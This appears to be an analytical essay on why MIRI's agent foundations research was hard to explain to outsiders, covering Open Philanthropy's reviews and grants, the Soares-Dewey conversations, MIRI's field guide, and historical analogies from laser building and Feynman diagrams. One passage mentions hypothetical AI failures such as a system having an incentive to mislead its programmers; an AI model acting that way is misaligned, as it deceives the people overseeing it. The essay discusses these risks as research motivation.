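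Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. It called the judgement about potential "particularly tentative". It compared the total output it had reviewed to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. It gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

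### Guessing why MIRI cared

Three of the published adviser reviews contain guesses about MIRI's reasons, and Soares corrected them. In the table below, a guess counts as right if he accepted it as one of his main reasons, partly right if he broadly agreed but changed the emphasis or said the guess missed the core, and wrong if he rejected it or ranked it low.

| Paper | Adviser's guess | Soares's correction | Score |
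|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Robust reasoning will resemble logical reasoning, so whatever obstructs proofs will obstruct practical reasoners | AI systems need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. Logic is the simplest setting for studying reasoners that cannot work everything out | Wrong |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (another adviser) | MIRI imagines a powerful agent that proves theorems about the world, and hopes its trouble with self-reference will shed light on other agents | More or less his view, but the main point is that basic theory of good reasoning has gaps | Partly right |
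| *Asymptotic Convergence* | AI systems that modify themselves will end up obeying a good theory of limited reasoning, so it is safer to start with one | Fairly plausible, but not high on his list | Wrong |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Methods with a better theoretical basis are likely to be safer | Close to his main reasons | Right |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Human concepts such as "atom" are approximations, and an AI whose goals depend on them could go wrong when it finds this out | Agrees, more or less, but would say that tools for logical uncertainty will probably cover ordinary uncertainty too | Partly right |
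| *Asymptotic Convergence* | The work may connect to counterfactuals and to situations unlike those a system has learned from | Agrees, more or less, but this misses the core of why he cares | Partly right |

One guess out of six was right, three were partly right and two were wrong. The first score may be harsh, because Soares added that the advisers already knew how he used logic, so the reviewer may only have worded the guess badly. The adviser whose review of *Inductive Coherence* is public made no guess, explaining that neither the paper nor MIRI's blog post really addressed the question. None of the advisers gave the argument that Soares considered central, that choosing an action is itself a problem of logical uncertainty.

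The right guess was the adviser's own view of why logical uncertainty might bear on safety, and the adviser did not attribute it to MIRI. The review calls it a relatively good reason to work on the subject but rates *Asymptotic Convergence* poorly. In the adviser's opinion, the theorem comes close to assuming what it needs, that whatever predicts short computations well will also predict long ones. The adviser therefore accepted Soares's reason for the research but thought the paper did little about it.

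Elsewhere, a wrong idea of the motive did affect the verdict. The second adviser on the proof-checker paper was unexcited, largely on the grounds that real agents will rely on rules of thumb rather than prove theorems. Soares replied that rules of thumb approximate something, and that if that thing would not work, they probably won't work well either. He wanted to know what makes self-reference reliable or unreliable in any sort of reasoner. An adviser who had known this could still have disagreed, but would have needed a different objection.

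The first adviser suggested that since people mostly manage to trust their own reasoning on the basis of experience, a machine that reasons with probabilities might be able to do the same and never encounter the logical obstacle. Soares agreed with most of this. He thought they really disagreed about how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about how far basic research can influence which kind of AI people build first. A paper about a proof checker could hardly settle either question, and Soares had not yet written up his position on them.

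### A hundred hours of conversation

Dewey should have been easy to convince. He had worked with MIRI and done alignment research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI's senior staff spent a lot of time with him. In October 2016, in a public exchange with a critic, Soares described how the conversations had gone wrong and took most of the blame.

Many of the early discussions were about specific failures. Dewey would ask, in effect, what an advanced AI system would do wrong if, and only if, its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly, but later thought he should have said immediately that MIRI mostly doesn't choose problems this way, and that he considers it a poor method for finding research that will matter in the long run. In his written comments on the reviews, he explained that MIRI's researchers instead imagine trying to design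 an aligned AI system in theory, with a computer the size of Jupiter, and look for steps that nobody knows how to carry out even in principle. A listener who expects a list of accidents will hear each example as a prediction, and if the prediction seems unlikely, the research will seem pointless, although the example was never the reason for doing it.

Soares also blamed the "transparency illusion", the tendency to overestimate how clearly other people can see what one means. Partway through the process, Dewey wrote a summary of what he had learned, and Soares found many places where Dewey had come away with a very different concept from the one Soares thought he had conveyed. Soares had not asked Dewey to explain the ideas back because he assumed this was unnecessary. He also admitted that several of the concepts had not been clear enough in his own head.

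Two well-informed people talked at length without noticing that they were misunderstanding each other, and a written summary exposed the problem. Being able to interrupt and ask was not enough here, though people often expect it to make up for what papers leave out. Soares's admission about his own concepts also suggests that MIRI may not have had a finished set of reasons to pass on, and some of what Dewey missed may not yet have existed in a form that anyone could learn.

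### Dewey's case for the work

In 2017 Dewey published the best argument he had found for highly reliable agent design. He and his colleagues had by then spent more than 100 hours trying to write down more detailed versions, partly in discussion with MIRI. He thought those versions neither captured MIRI's views very well nor persuaded anyone at Open Philanthropy, so he fell back on a simple case:

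1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers therefore need to understand deeply what they are doing, starting with an account of reasoning and decision-making.
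5. The case depends on the value of fundamental understanding for avoiding problems nobody has thought of. It does not depend on any particular predicted failure.

Someone could accept all five steps and still have no reason to study logical uncertainty or the five-and-ten problem. The argument supports basic research into how AI systems should reason, and Dewey presented MIRI's programme as one kind of basic research. As he understood it, MIRI did not rule out other kinds, but knew of none that looked as valuable. Dewey's summary, the best an informed outsider could produce, does not explain why MIRI picked these problems, a choice Soares had described as a matter of mathematical intuition.

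Dewey gave roughly a 25% chance that the research would apply to advanced AI systems at all. Given how few AI researchers supported it, he gave a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% because he expected them to do other research. He thought it about 75% likely that another approach, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, was more promising. He still considered 10% high enough to justify funding some of the work, and thought MIRI was about the right size for it.

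His main objection to the work's usefulness was that he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI is very close to the kind of theory MIRI wanted, but it did not seem to him to have been applicable to real systems. This objection does not depend on how well he understood MIRI's motives. Soares answered that AIXI had had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. Soares preferred to compare MIRI's aims with the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and pointed out that Bayesian reasoning helps machine learning researchers justify their methods. Both of them knew what the research was for, but they disagreed about which precedents count.

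They were still misunderstanding each other about failures, though. Soares called steps 2 and 3 a decent summary of MIRI's thinking but reworded step 3. He meant design choices that look small early on but make the finished system extremely hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a null character instead of storing its length at the start, which was still causing security holes decades later. If a careful team's AI project failed, he expected the system would most likely either not work or be obviously misaligned in a way the team could not fix in reasonable time. He also wanted less emphasis on unforeseen problems, because MIRI often thought about easily foreseen kinds of failure.

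This confused Dewey. He had come to think that failures were the wrong way to understand the research, and Soares's own example, logical uncertainty, looked like a problem chosen without reference to any failure. MIRI's reply finally explained how the research relates to failures. MIRI's whole outlook is based on predictable kinds of failure, such as a system having an incentive to mislead its programmers, or having a goal that matches the intended one only while the system is weak. Research problems usually don't correspond to failures one to one. A better theory of counterfactuals, for example, should make AI systems easier to understand and so help with many of these failures. Dewey was still asking for this explanation a year after the review, although it takes only a few sentences.

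### Poor communication, weak reasons or the wrong papers

Gregory Lewis, the critic Soares was replying to in October 2016, did not believe that misunderstanding explained the reviews. He had been complaining about MIRI's lack of tangible results for more than four years. Soares's explanation relied on inferential distance, the number of reasoning steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. Soares said that MIRI had been thinking about its problems for over a decade and deliberately chose topics that look unimportant or intractable from standard points of view. He added that understanding alignment research could take the equivalent of several university courses, and that nobody had written the textbooks.

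Lewis found it hard to imagine a fairer review. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, Dewey had spent 100 hours on it, and outside experts had read the papers. He wrote that blaming the result on a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong things or not doing much good research. The objection is strong because a group that attributes every unfavourable verdict to misunderstanding cannot learn from reviews that it is wrong.

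The misunderstanding may still have been real. The advisers' guesses and the confusion over failures are on record, and Dewey wrote in 2017 that he had often come away from conversations with MIRI without clearly stated reasons. MIRI acknowledged that it might have explained its work poorly, or that the importance of its results might be inherently hard to assess from the papers alone. Soares accepted that it was reasonable for Lewis to stay sceptical until MIRI had clearer successes.

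Dewey also thought that poor communication was only a small part of the explanation. He found the reviewers' descriptions of the papers, including their intended connection to AI risk, generally thoughtful and accurate as far as he could tell. If the verdicts had come from misunderstanding, he would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction, despite MIRI's unusual style and its position outside academia.

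Dewey's evidence is good on the mathematics but weaker on the motives. The reviewers mostly described the theorems correctly, but the comparison with Soares's corrections shows that the advisers were much less reliable about why MIRI wanted them. Dewey also judged their accuracy by his own understanding, which had itself needed correction. The best counterargument he knew was that few professional philosophers championed MIRI's decision theory, even though he believed it was a significant advance in philosophy, partly because a few philosophers who had evaluated it seriously thought so. He did blame social dynamics and poor communication for this, but he had no similar independent support for the rest of MIRI's theoretical work.

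Some of MIRI's defenders thought the reviewers had judged the wrong thing. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who donated to MIRI that winter, called the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student quite unfair. He valued MIRI for framing problems, and suspected the reviewers had mainly looked at how hard the solutions were. Steinhardt, one of the advisers, answered by quoting external reviewers who had asked whether the definitions suited the problem and why these properties were the right ones to want. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the reviewers had paid significant attention to the theory as well as the theorems. He now thought MIRI was either building something useful and explaining it badly, or not building anything useful. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy suspected that work whose value nobody could clearly express might not have much value.

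Lewis asked why MIRI had not submitted its best work by academic standards. Soares replied that he had sent what MIRI considered its most important results, and that they didn't suit the way the review used them. Reviewers judged *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* separately, although he counted them as one result. MIRI had also offered a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, the problem of how players can all take seriously the strategies that the others really use. Soares gave that paper at least a 40% chance of a good external review, far higher than he gave any of the four that reviewers read. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, to see what an additional hire might contribute, and wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on.

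A better selection of papers would probably have improved the technical verdict. It would have had less effect on the verdict on relevance, because the advisers were judging the agenda as a whole. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if people developed transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. The grain of truth paper would not have changed that judgement, which was about where AI was heading.

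Christiano's position does not clearly support either side. Of the four advisers, he had thought about these topics the longest, and Open Philanthropy found that he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better and see more clearly how the work could help. On Lewis's view, the best-informed adviser should be at least as doubtful as the others. But Christiano had started out with an approach like MIRI's and moved towards machine learning, so knowing the reasons well did not keep him on these problems. He is also only one case, and an unusual one because he had collaborated with MIRI.

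Misunderstanding best explains why outsiders could not say why these particular problems were the right ones. It explains their doubts about relevance less well. Soares recognised several of those doubts as real disagreements, and the adviser who worked out his main reason without help was still unimpressed.

### Reviewers and newcomers

A student who wants to join the field can start with the 2014 agenda, follow the citations, and spend months on one confusion. Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers filled in a form about a paper they had not chosen, and one admitted to having looked at other MIRI papers "not very carefully". They also had their own research programmes. A specialist in online learning who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* asked why it had not simply used a standard method that averages the forecasters' predictions. The paper uses an example of repeated coin flips to show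 why such methods fail. A newcomer with no favourite method might have paid more attention to the example, but might also not have understood it.

Dewey was closer to a motivated newcomer, but he had to answer the harder question of whether this research deserved money more than the alternatives did. A newcomer can begin useful work after seeing why a problem is confusing, without first deciding whether it has a 10% or a 50% chance of mattering.

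Settling the matter would take a comparison between readers who get only the papers and readers who also get an informal account of how the authors reached the problem, and nobody ran one. The review of *Inductive Coherence* comes closest. The adviser had learned from MIRI's April blog post that MIRI had two notions of good reasoning and was struggling to reconcile them. In Open Philanthropy's collection, the adviser calls this "perhaps more interesting" than the paper and can imagine it leading somewhere, which it soon did when MIRI announced logical induction. So a short post conveyed part of the framing that the papers lacked, though the adviser still could not say what any of it had to do with safety. Later newcomers had more to read, including a 2017 post by Taylor on the motivations for the research.

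### The 2017 grant

Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the earlier grant. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

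Open Philanthropy's main reason for making a large grant to MIRI was a single very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it said there was now a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

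This supports the complaint about the choice of papers more than the other explanations. MIRI had a stronger result to show, and an expert admired it. Outsiders cannot tell whether that expert understood MIRI's reasons or only liked the mathematics. When a reader later asked for the reasoning behind the grant, Open Philanthropy answered that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's name or arguments.

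## Learning the reasons through conversation

Dewey spent much of his 100 hours in conversation, but still came away with concepts that Soares did not recognise as his own. MIRI continued to rely on conversation to bring people into the field. It held workshops, paid interns and supported local groups. In 2019 Abram Demski posted MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which includes advice on how two people can discuss an unfinished idea without misunderstanding each other.

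### Restating, correcting and reacting

MIRI found that conversations go better when only two people do most of the talking at a time. It calls them the transmitter, who tries to convey a question, a chain of reasoning or some background, and the receiver, who tries to understand it. The transmitter tailors the explanation to the receiver instead of trying to help four or five people follow at once. Anyone else in the room should say less than 10% of the words and watch for misunderstandings, including cases where both people agree that an idea makes sense but neither has understood it.

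The receiver's main tool is restating the idea in different words so that the transmitter can correct it. Soares had skipped this step with Dewey. MIRI also warns receivers against mistaking an idea for a similar one they already know. It suggests that they look for two interpretations and ask a question that distinguishes between them.

A conversation about the five-and-ten problem could clear up a misunderstanding that someone reading the theorem alone might keep for years. A listener who can't tell whether MIRI is predicting a bug or pointing out a confusion about choice could ask whether occasional random actions would solve the problem. The speaker could then explain why they wouldn't, and the listener could drop the idea of a bug.

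Speakers also mention things that authors leave out. MIRI encourages speakers to make claims they know to be wrong, as long as the claims keep them in touch with their intuitions, and to warn listeners that they are doing so. If an idea has a fatal flaw, listeners should still try to find out what made it attractive. They therefore hear about dead ends and why somebody pursued them, which the papers on logical induction left out.

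A newcomer can also learn from how researchers react to a result. MIRI's review of 2018 gives such reactions as numerical scores. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each problem area, and afterwards he scored the published work on the same scale. He had expected a 3, or "modest" progress, on both decision theory and embedded world-models, but he gave decision theory a 2 and world-models a 1. The scores cover only published work, and MIRI kept more of its work private that year than he had expected.

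Most of these scores come without reasons, but MIRI did comment on a construction by Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. They fit logical induction into standard Bayesian probability by building a Bayesian reasoner that trusts a logical inductor and regularly receives its beliefs. MIRI called this "arguably cheating" and was not sure it had any new desirable properties. This suggests that MIRI gives little credit to a construction that meets the formal definition but leaves the hard part to something else. A colleague could have asked Garrabrant to explain every score this way.

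All this is advice from practitioners. MIRI called its models of how groups work "half-baked" and offered no test of whether people who follow them understand each other better. The advice is still good evidence of what MIRI thought went wrong in ordinary conversation, and the list closely matches what went wrong with Dewey.

### Workshops, local groups and fellowships

MIRI's oldest format was the research workshop, where invited mathematicians spent several days working on open problems with its staff. Its other programmes reached more people but varied in how much contact with the researchers they offered.

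MIRI helped pay the basic expenses of MIRIx groups, which were outside groups that wanted to work on open problems in AI safety. When it released the field guide, it named groups that were starting up or becoming more active in Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver. The guide advises founders to begin with one or two partners and then invite three to six new people, not 20 or 30. In one suggested format, everyone lists questions or confusions, splits into small groups for 45 minutes, and then comes back together to report. The guide recommends that fewer than half of the meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, centre on existing material.

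MIRI wanted these groups to start doing research on the first afternoon, because it thought that people who planned to study before contributing might never feel ready. This may be a good way to produce researchers, but it is a weaker way to pass on MIRI's reasons, since a group whose members had never talked with MIRI's staff would still have to get those reasons from texts. MIRI suggested that groups send each other "ambassadors", which would have helped if the ambassadors included people who had worked with its staff.

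The AI Summer Fellows Program offered much more contact. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. In 2018 the program lasted two and a half weeks, and MIRI received more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 applications for 20 places the year before. The fellows finished by writing a batch of blog posts on topics such as the conceptual problems with utility functions.

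MIRI also took on nine research interns in 2018 for an average of about two and a half months, at a total cost of roughly $170,000. Its summer interns attended the fellows programme and a joint research workshop with interns from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley. Evan Hubinger, who had been a MIRI research intern, was the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, written with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators. MIRI said the paper contained much of what it had learned that year about subsystem alignment.

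MIRI ran eight AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops in 2018, paying all expenses for programmers and computer scientists who wanted to start thinking about alignment. Participants heard about AI risk, CFAR-style reasoning techniques, and the research of MIRI and other safety groups. MIRI wanted to help them decide whether and how to contribute, and to find out whether they might join it or a similar organisation. One participant joined the staff that year, four became interns and about ten more had good prospects of being hired. Many of these recruits were probably for MIRI's newer software-based programme, which needed skills that MIRI found "a lot easier to hire for". MIRI had stopped running the workshops by June 2022, according to a note added to Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which refers newcomers to the field guide instead.

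### Learning to build a laser

Sociologists have studied how much scientists can learn without this kind of contact. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced the spread of a new laser from Canada to Britain. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at higher pressure the current tends to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses of current across the tube. Its "transversely excited atmospheric" (TEA) laser first worked in 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970.

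In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the five North American laboratories that the technique had come through. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. In four of the 12 transfers he mapped, somebody had gone to work at another laboratory for a while.

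Some of the written accounts failed because their authors held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that its authors have built the device, but never gives enough detail for anyone else to build it. Scientists who felt they were competing answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing the visitor had not thought to ask about.

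Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the example of a large, heavy capacitor that supplied the laser with current. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser would not work. Someone who had visited a successful laboratory would copy the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, without having to know why it was there.

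Even a direct conversation could mislead. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. Collins found that one laboratory could not manage to make electrodes this way. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

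Like the laser builders, MIRI's researchers had trouble explaining parts of their own work. Soares had been unclear about some of his own concepts, and one laser builder told Collins that he had four theories of how the device worked, which contradicted each other. People can evidently pass on an ability they cannot explain, as long as the learner can watch them use it. If choosing a good problem is that sort of ability, people could learn it during a summer in MIRI's office but not from a paper.

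The comparison fails because it is harder to tell whether someone has learned the reasons for the research than whether they have learned to build a laser. A working TEA laser produces a beam that can make the laboratory wall smoke. There is no such test of whether a student understands why logical uncertainty matters, and a student who has misunderstood may feel just as confident. Collins had the same difficulty in his next project, on early detectors of gravitational waves. He had planned to trace who learned to build a working detector, but then realised that the physicists were arguing about what a working detector would do. He told Physics Today that such disputes end in something more like a social agreement. If only MIRI's researchers can judge whether a newcomer has understood their framing, there is a similar risk that they will come to treat agreement with it as understanding.

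Collins knew that his case was unusually favourable. He had chosen experimental physicists because their skills are easier to observe, and earlier surveys suggested that theorists were not aware of learning much outside formal channels. He thought that theorists also depended on personal contact and might not notice it, but his laser study could not show this.

### The spread of Feynman diagrams

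A later study by the historian David Kaiser provides better evidence about theorists. In 1948 Richard Feynman invented a way to organise calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. These calculations could involve hundreds of terms. Feynman drew a diagram for each term, with lines for the particles and a point wherever an electron emits or absorbs a photon. Each point multiplies the term by the electron's charge, which is small in the units physicists use, so diagrams with many points usually matter less and can often be ignored.

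Anyone can copy a Feynman diagram, but *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (Kaiser, 2005) describes how physicists struggled to understand and use them. The 28 theorists who first saw the diagrams, at a private meeting in Pennsylvania, could not follow them, and Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac kept interrupting. Hans Bethe, an expert in the theory who worked alongside Feynman at Cornell, repeatedly had to ask him for coaching. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers wrote to each other to work out why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation. As late as 1953, a senior physicist at Stanford thought it worth mentioning in a letter of recommendation that a student understood the technique.

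Kaiser credits the spread of the diagrams mainly to Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who talked with Feynman often in the spring of 1948 and drove across the country with him that summer. Dyson then went to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where postdoctoral researchers learned the method and took it to their next jobs. Of the people who first used the diagrams in the journal *Physical Review* between 1949 and 1954, 37% were graduate students and 45% were postdocs, according to teaching slides from Kaiser's university (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2020). They were in contact with each other, and no textbook on the method came out until 1955.

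These figures don't prove that contact made the difference, since young physicists may also have had more time and more reason to learn a new method. Dyson also derived and explained the diagrams in writing, which helped others use them. Feynman himself was slow to publish, according to Physics Today's review of Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart*. Still, so many experts failed to learn the technique from a lecture by its inventor that it is hard to believe theory is easily passed on in writing.

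Physicists passed on a method of calculation in this way, and its meaning changed as it spread. Kaiser writes in *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) that physicists drew and interpreted the diagrams differently from place to place, and that Feynman's own ideas about them were not the most important influence. This did physics little harm, because people who understood the drawings differently could still compare their answers. The three correspondents of 1950 knew something was wrong because their numbers did not match. Soares and Dewey had no similar sign of a problem until Dewey wrote his summary.

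Theorems in agent foundations resemble Feynman's diagrams in that people can use them without agreeing on their purpose. Two mathematicians with different views of what logical induction is for can check the same proof and agree that it is correct. MIRI's reasons for wanting the theorem are more like Feynman's interpretation of the diagrams, which was lost. The history of the diagrams therefore supports the view that theorists need personal contact to learn a technique, but it also suggests that contact is unlikely to preserve the original motive.

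Physicists also had a stronger incentive to persist. Anyone who mastered the diagrams could soon do and publish calculations that the previous generation had tried and failed to do, whereas someone who masters MIRI's framing gets a list of hard problems. If that person gives up after a few conversations, the teaching may have been poor, but they may also have correctly judged that the problems would not be worth the effort.

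### Few speakers and willing listeners

In Collins's study, every laboratory that successfully taught others to build the laser had already built one. People twice tried to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built one, and both attempts failed. Dyson could pass on Feynman's method because he had learned to use it. If the same applies to agent foundations, only people who have done the research can teach its framing, and there are very few of them.

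Teaching by conversation also takes time from the people best able to do the research. One of the laser's inventors said he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that demands for lectures and appearances halted his development programme for a year. The British laboratory that taught most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries piled up. MIRI was aware of this sort of limit. It compared alignment to moving a solid iron cube a metre wide, which would take about 150 people to lift, although only about ten can fit around it. MIRIx was meant to make room for more people, and MIRI wrote that it did not want to become the authority on how anyone should think about the problem.

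The organisers of AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network), a month-long seminar near Prague in 2026, encouraged the 30 participants to teach each other. *AFFINE: a retrospective* (2026) explains that good mentors are scarce and that relying on one discourages people from taking the initiative. The organisers had an app made in which participants could offer to explain a topic to anyone who wanted to learn it. Participants learned mostly from each other, often at whiteboards, and the organisers planned to leave even more time for this.

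Collins's failed go-betweens are a reason to doubt that this will work for the framing. A participant who learned about counterfactuals on Tuesday and explained them on Thursday might be passing on a misunderstanding, which could reach several people before anyone with research experience heard it. Teaching does force people to find gaps in their own understanding, as the organisers point out. But they measured the result by asking participants for ratings, and a month later the seminar averaged 8.6 out of 10 for its effect on participants' model of the alignment problem. This shows that participants felt their thinking had changed, but not whether their new models matched those of the mentors or whether either were right.

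Conversation also encourages deference. A newcomer talking to a respected researcher may want to be liked or hired, and so may find it harder to disagree than someone reading a paper in their own time. MIRI, which did not want a hundred people starting from the same assumptions, tried to counter this by telling people to throw out "the whole question of authority" and ask what their own questions were.

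Some of MIRI's other advice tends to have the opposite effect. MIRI suggested that groups build commitment as a martial arts school does, with small tasks and rewards that grow over time. It told organisers to admit members on instinct, without having to justify their decisions, and to turn away people who did not fit the group's mood. It also told listeners to assume that the speaker's idea is interesting and to hold back criticism until the idea is clear. This is a sensible way to draw out a half-formed thought, but a newcomer who does it will understand the reasons for the research better and test them later, perhaps after joining the group and making friends there.

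Participants at AFFINE deferred to the organisers from the start. The organisers told them that nobody would judge them on their output, but participants did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through, the organisers called everyone together and told them to stop focusing on results that would impress others. In the end they stated the goal, which was ambitious theory, with nothing empirical and nothing that anyone could make much progress on in a month. This cleared up the confusion, but it also told 30 people which kind of work would earn approval.

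### Teaching or selection

MIRI used to hire for a close fit on research taste, so it is hard to tell how much its programmes taught. Someone who met that standard and could explain MIRI's framing fluently after a summer in Berkeley may have learned it there, or may have arrived with most of it and mainly gained the vocabulary and some colleagues. People who didn't share MIRI's taste would have dropped out earlier, and nobody would count them as failures of teaching.

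The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of the Summer Fellows Program. MIRI judged that the 2018 programme had been more successful than earlier ones at digging into alignment problems. That year MIRI had places for fewer than 18% of applicants, compared with 40% in 2017, and called the pool extremely strong. It also made the programme more mathematical. Better teaching, better students or the change in subject matter could each have produced the improvement.

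The recruitment figures from the workshops for computer scientists have the same weakness. MIRI reported one hire and four interns, which shows that it found people it wanted. It gave these numbers without total attendance, so they don't provide a success rate. Part of the workshops' purpose was also to find out who was already suited to the work.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the effects of teaching from those of selection. Before a programme begins, every applicant would write a page on why logical uncertainty matters for alignment and which of several partial results counts as the most progress. The organisers would admit the strongest applicants as usual and choose among the borderline ones by lottery. After the programme, everyone would write the page again, including those who lost the lottery and had only the published material to read. Researchers would then grade all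 the pages without knowing who had written them or when.

If conversation teaches the framing, borderline applicants who won the lottery should improve clearly more than those who lost it. If MIRI was mostly selecting people who already understood the framing, the strongest applicants would score well before they arrived, and the lottery's winners and losers would end up with similar scores. The 170 applicants would have included enough borderline cases to try this, but with perhaps 20 people in each group, only a large difference could be told apart from chance.

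The graders would also need to separate understanding from agreement. Each participant could state MIRI's reasons as strongly as possible and then, on a separate sheet, say whether they found them convincing. If many participants stated the reasons well but were not convinced, that would suggest they had understood the reasons and found them weak. If they stated the reasons poorly and were not convinced, that would point to a failure of communication. The most worrying result for the field would be participants who stated the reasons poorly but found them convincing, because that would mean its programmes recruited people who liked the atmosphere or trusted the speakers.

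Following people whose taste initially differed from MIRI's would also help. A programme that admits only people who already find the problems attractive cannot show that it can make them attractive to others. Christiano's move to machine learning is one case in the opposite direction. Neither MIRI nor AFFINE reported results of this kind for their programmes, and MIRI's emphasis on fit suggests that selection explains much of why participants shared its taste.

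### After the team left MIRI

In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out its turn to policy and communications. One of his colleagues disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run. The colleague wanted MIRI to use its agent foundations experience to produce theory that could support regulation.

MIRI's leaders considered giving the agent foundations team a different focus or letting it become a separate group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella. MIRI decided against both before the team left in June 2024. In a comment under MIRI's newsletter, an employee wrote that it was still good that the work existed.

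The newsletter described the team's departure as "parting ways". In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's departure, and later on grant applications and job hunting. He opened a Patreon account to take monthly payments from supporters, and planned to keep working on "tiling agents", the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety.

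At MIRI he had also grown tired of secret research, which he thought had slowed the work by cutting it off from feedback. He planned to write more in public and to let outsiders listen to more of his research calls. Listeners hear the corrections and false starts that used to stay inside MIRI's office, without first having to pass an interview.

The team did not find a new organisation to work in together. An adviser who was trying to arrange a legal sponsor commented on the newsletter that sponsorship would probably work out for most of the individuals, but that they had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda. AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making programme, on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received only relatively small amounts. According to a later comment, it still looked as if they would have to apply for funding individually.

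Meetings now serve some of the purposes that MIRI's office once did. Carnegie Mellon University hosted one on agent foundations in 2025. In November of that year, the University of Sydney held a seminar series on the mathematics of AI safety, where Cole Wyeth, co-author of the paper on AIXI's embeddedness failures, spoke about Solomonoff induction. The organisers wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject", and one of their main aims was to state some guiding questions.

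AFFINE's seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026, and its announcement, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, offered free accommodation and food. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts (2026), in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to take part remotely. The seminar's retrospective names 19 mentors, including Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate who has her own research group. According to the retrospective, the ability to find the right questions is becoming more valuable as AI systems take over well-specified work such as coding and technical mathematics, because the systems will probably improve more slowly at problems that nobody has framed yet.

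The largest of these gatherings is ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment. AI Safety Tracker, a listing site, described ILIAD's meeting in Berkeley on 3–7 August 2026 as an event for more than 100 researchers. The site listed agent foundations as one of six topics, which also included singular learning theory, the use of geometry to study how neural networks learn. Presumably far fewer people came specifically for agent foundations.

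These efforts have far less money than MIRI had. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year on all its activities from 2019 to 2023. After the seminar, AFFINE asked donors to support its core team of three, who planned to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar for January. Their tasks included studying MIRI's old workshops.

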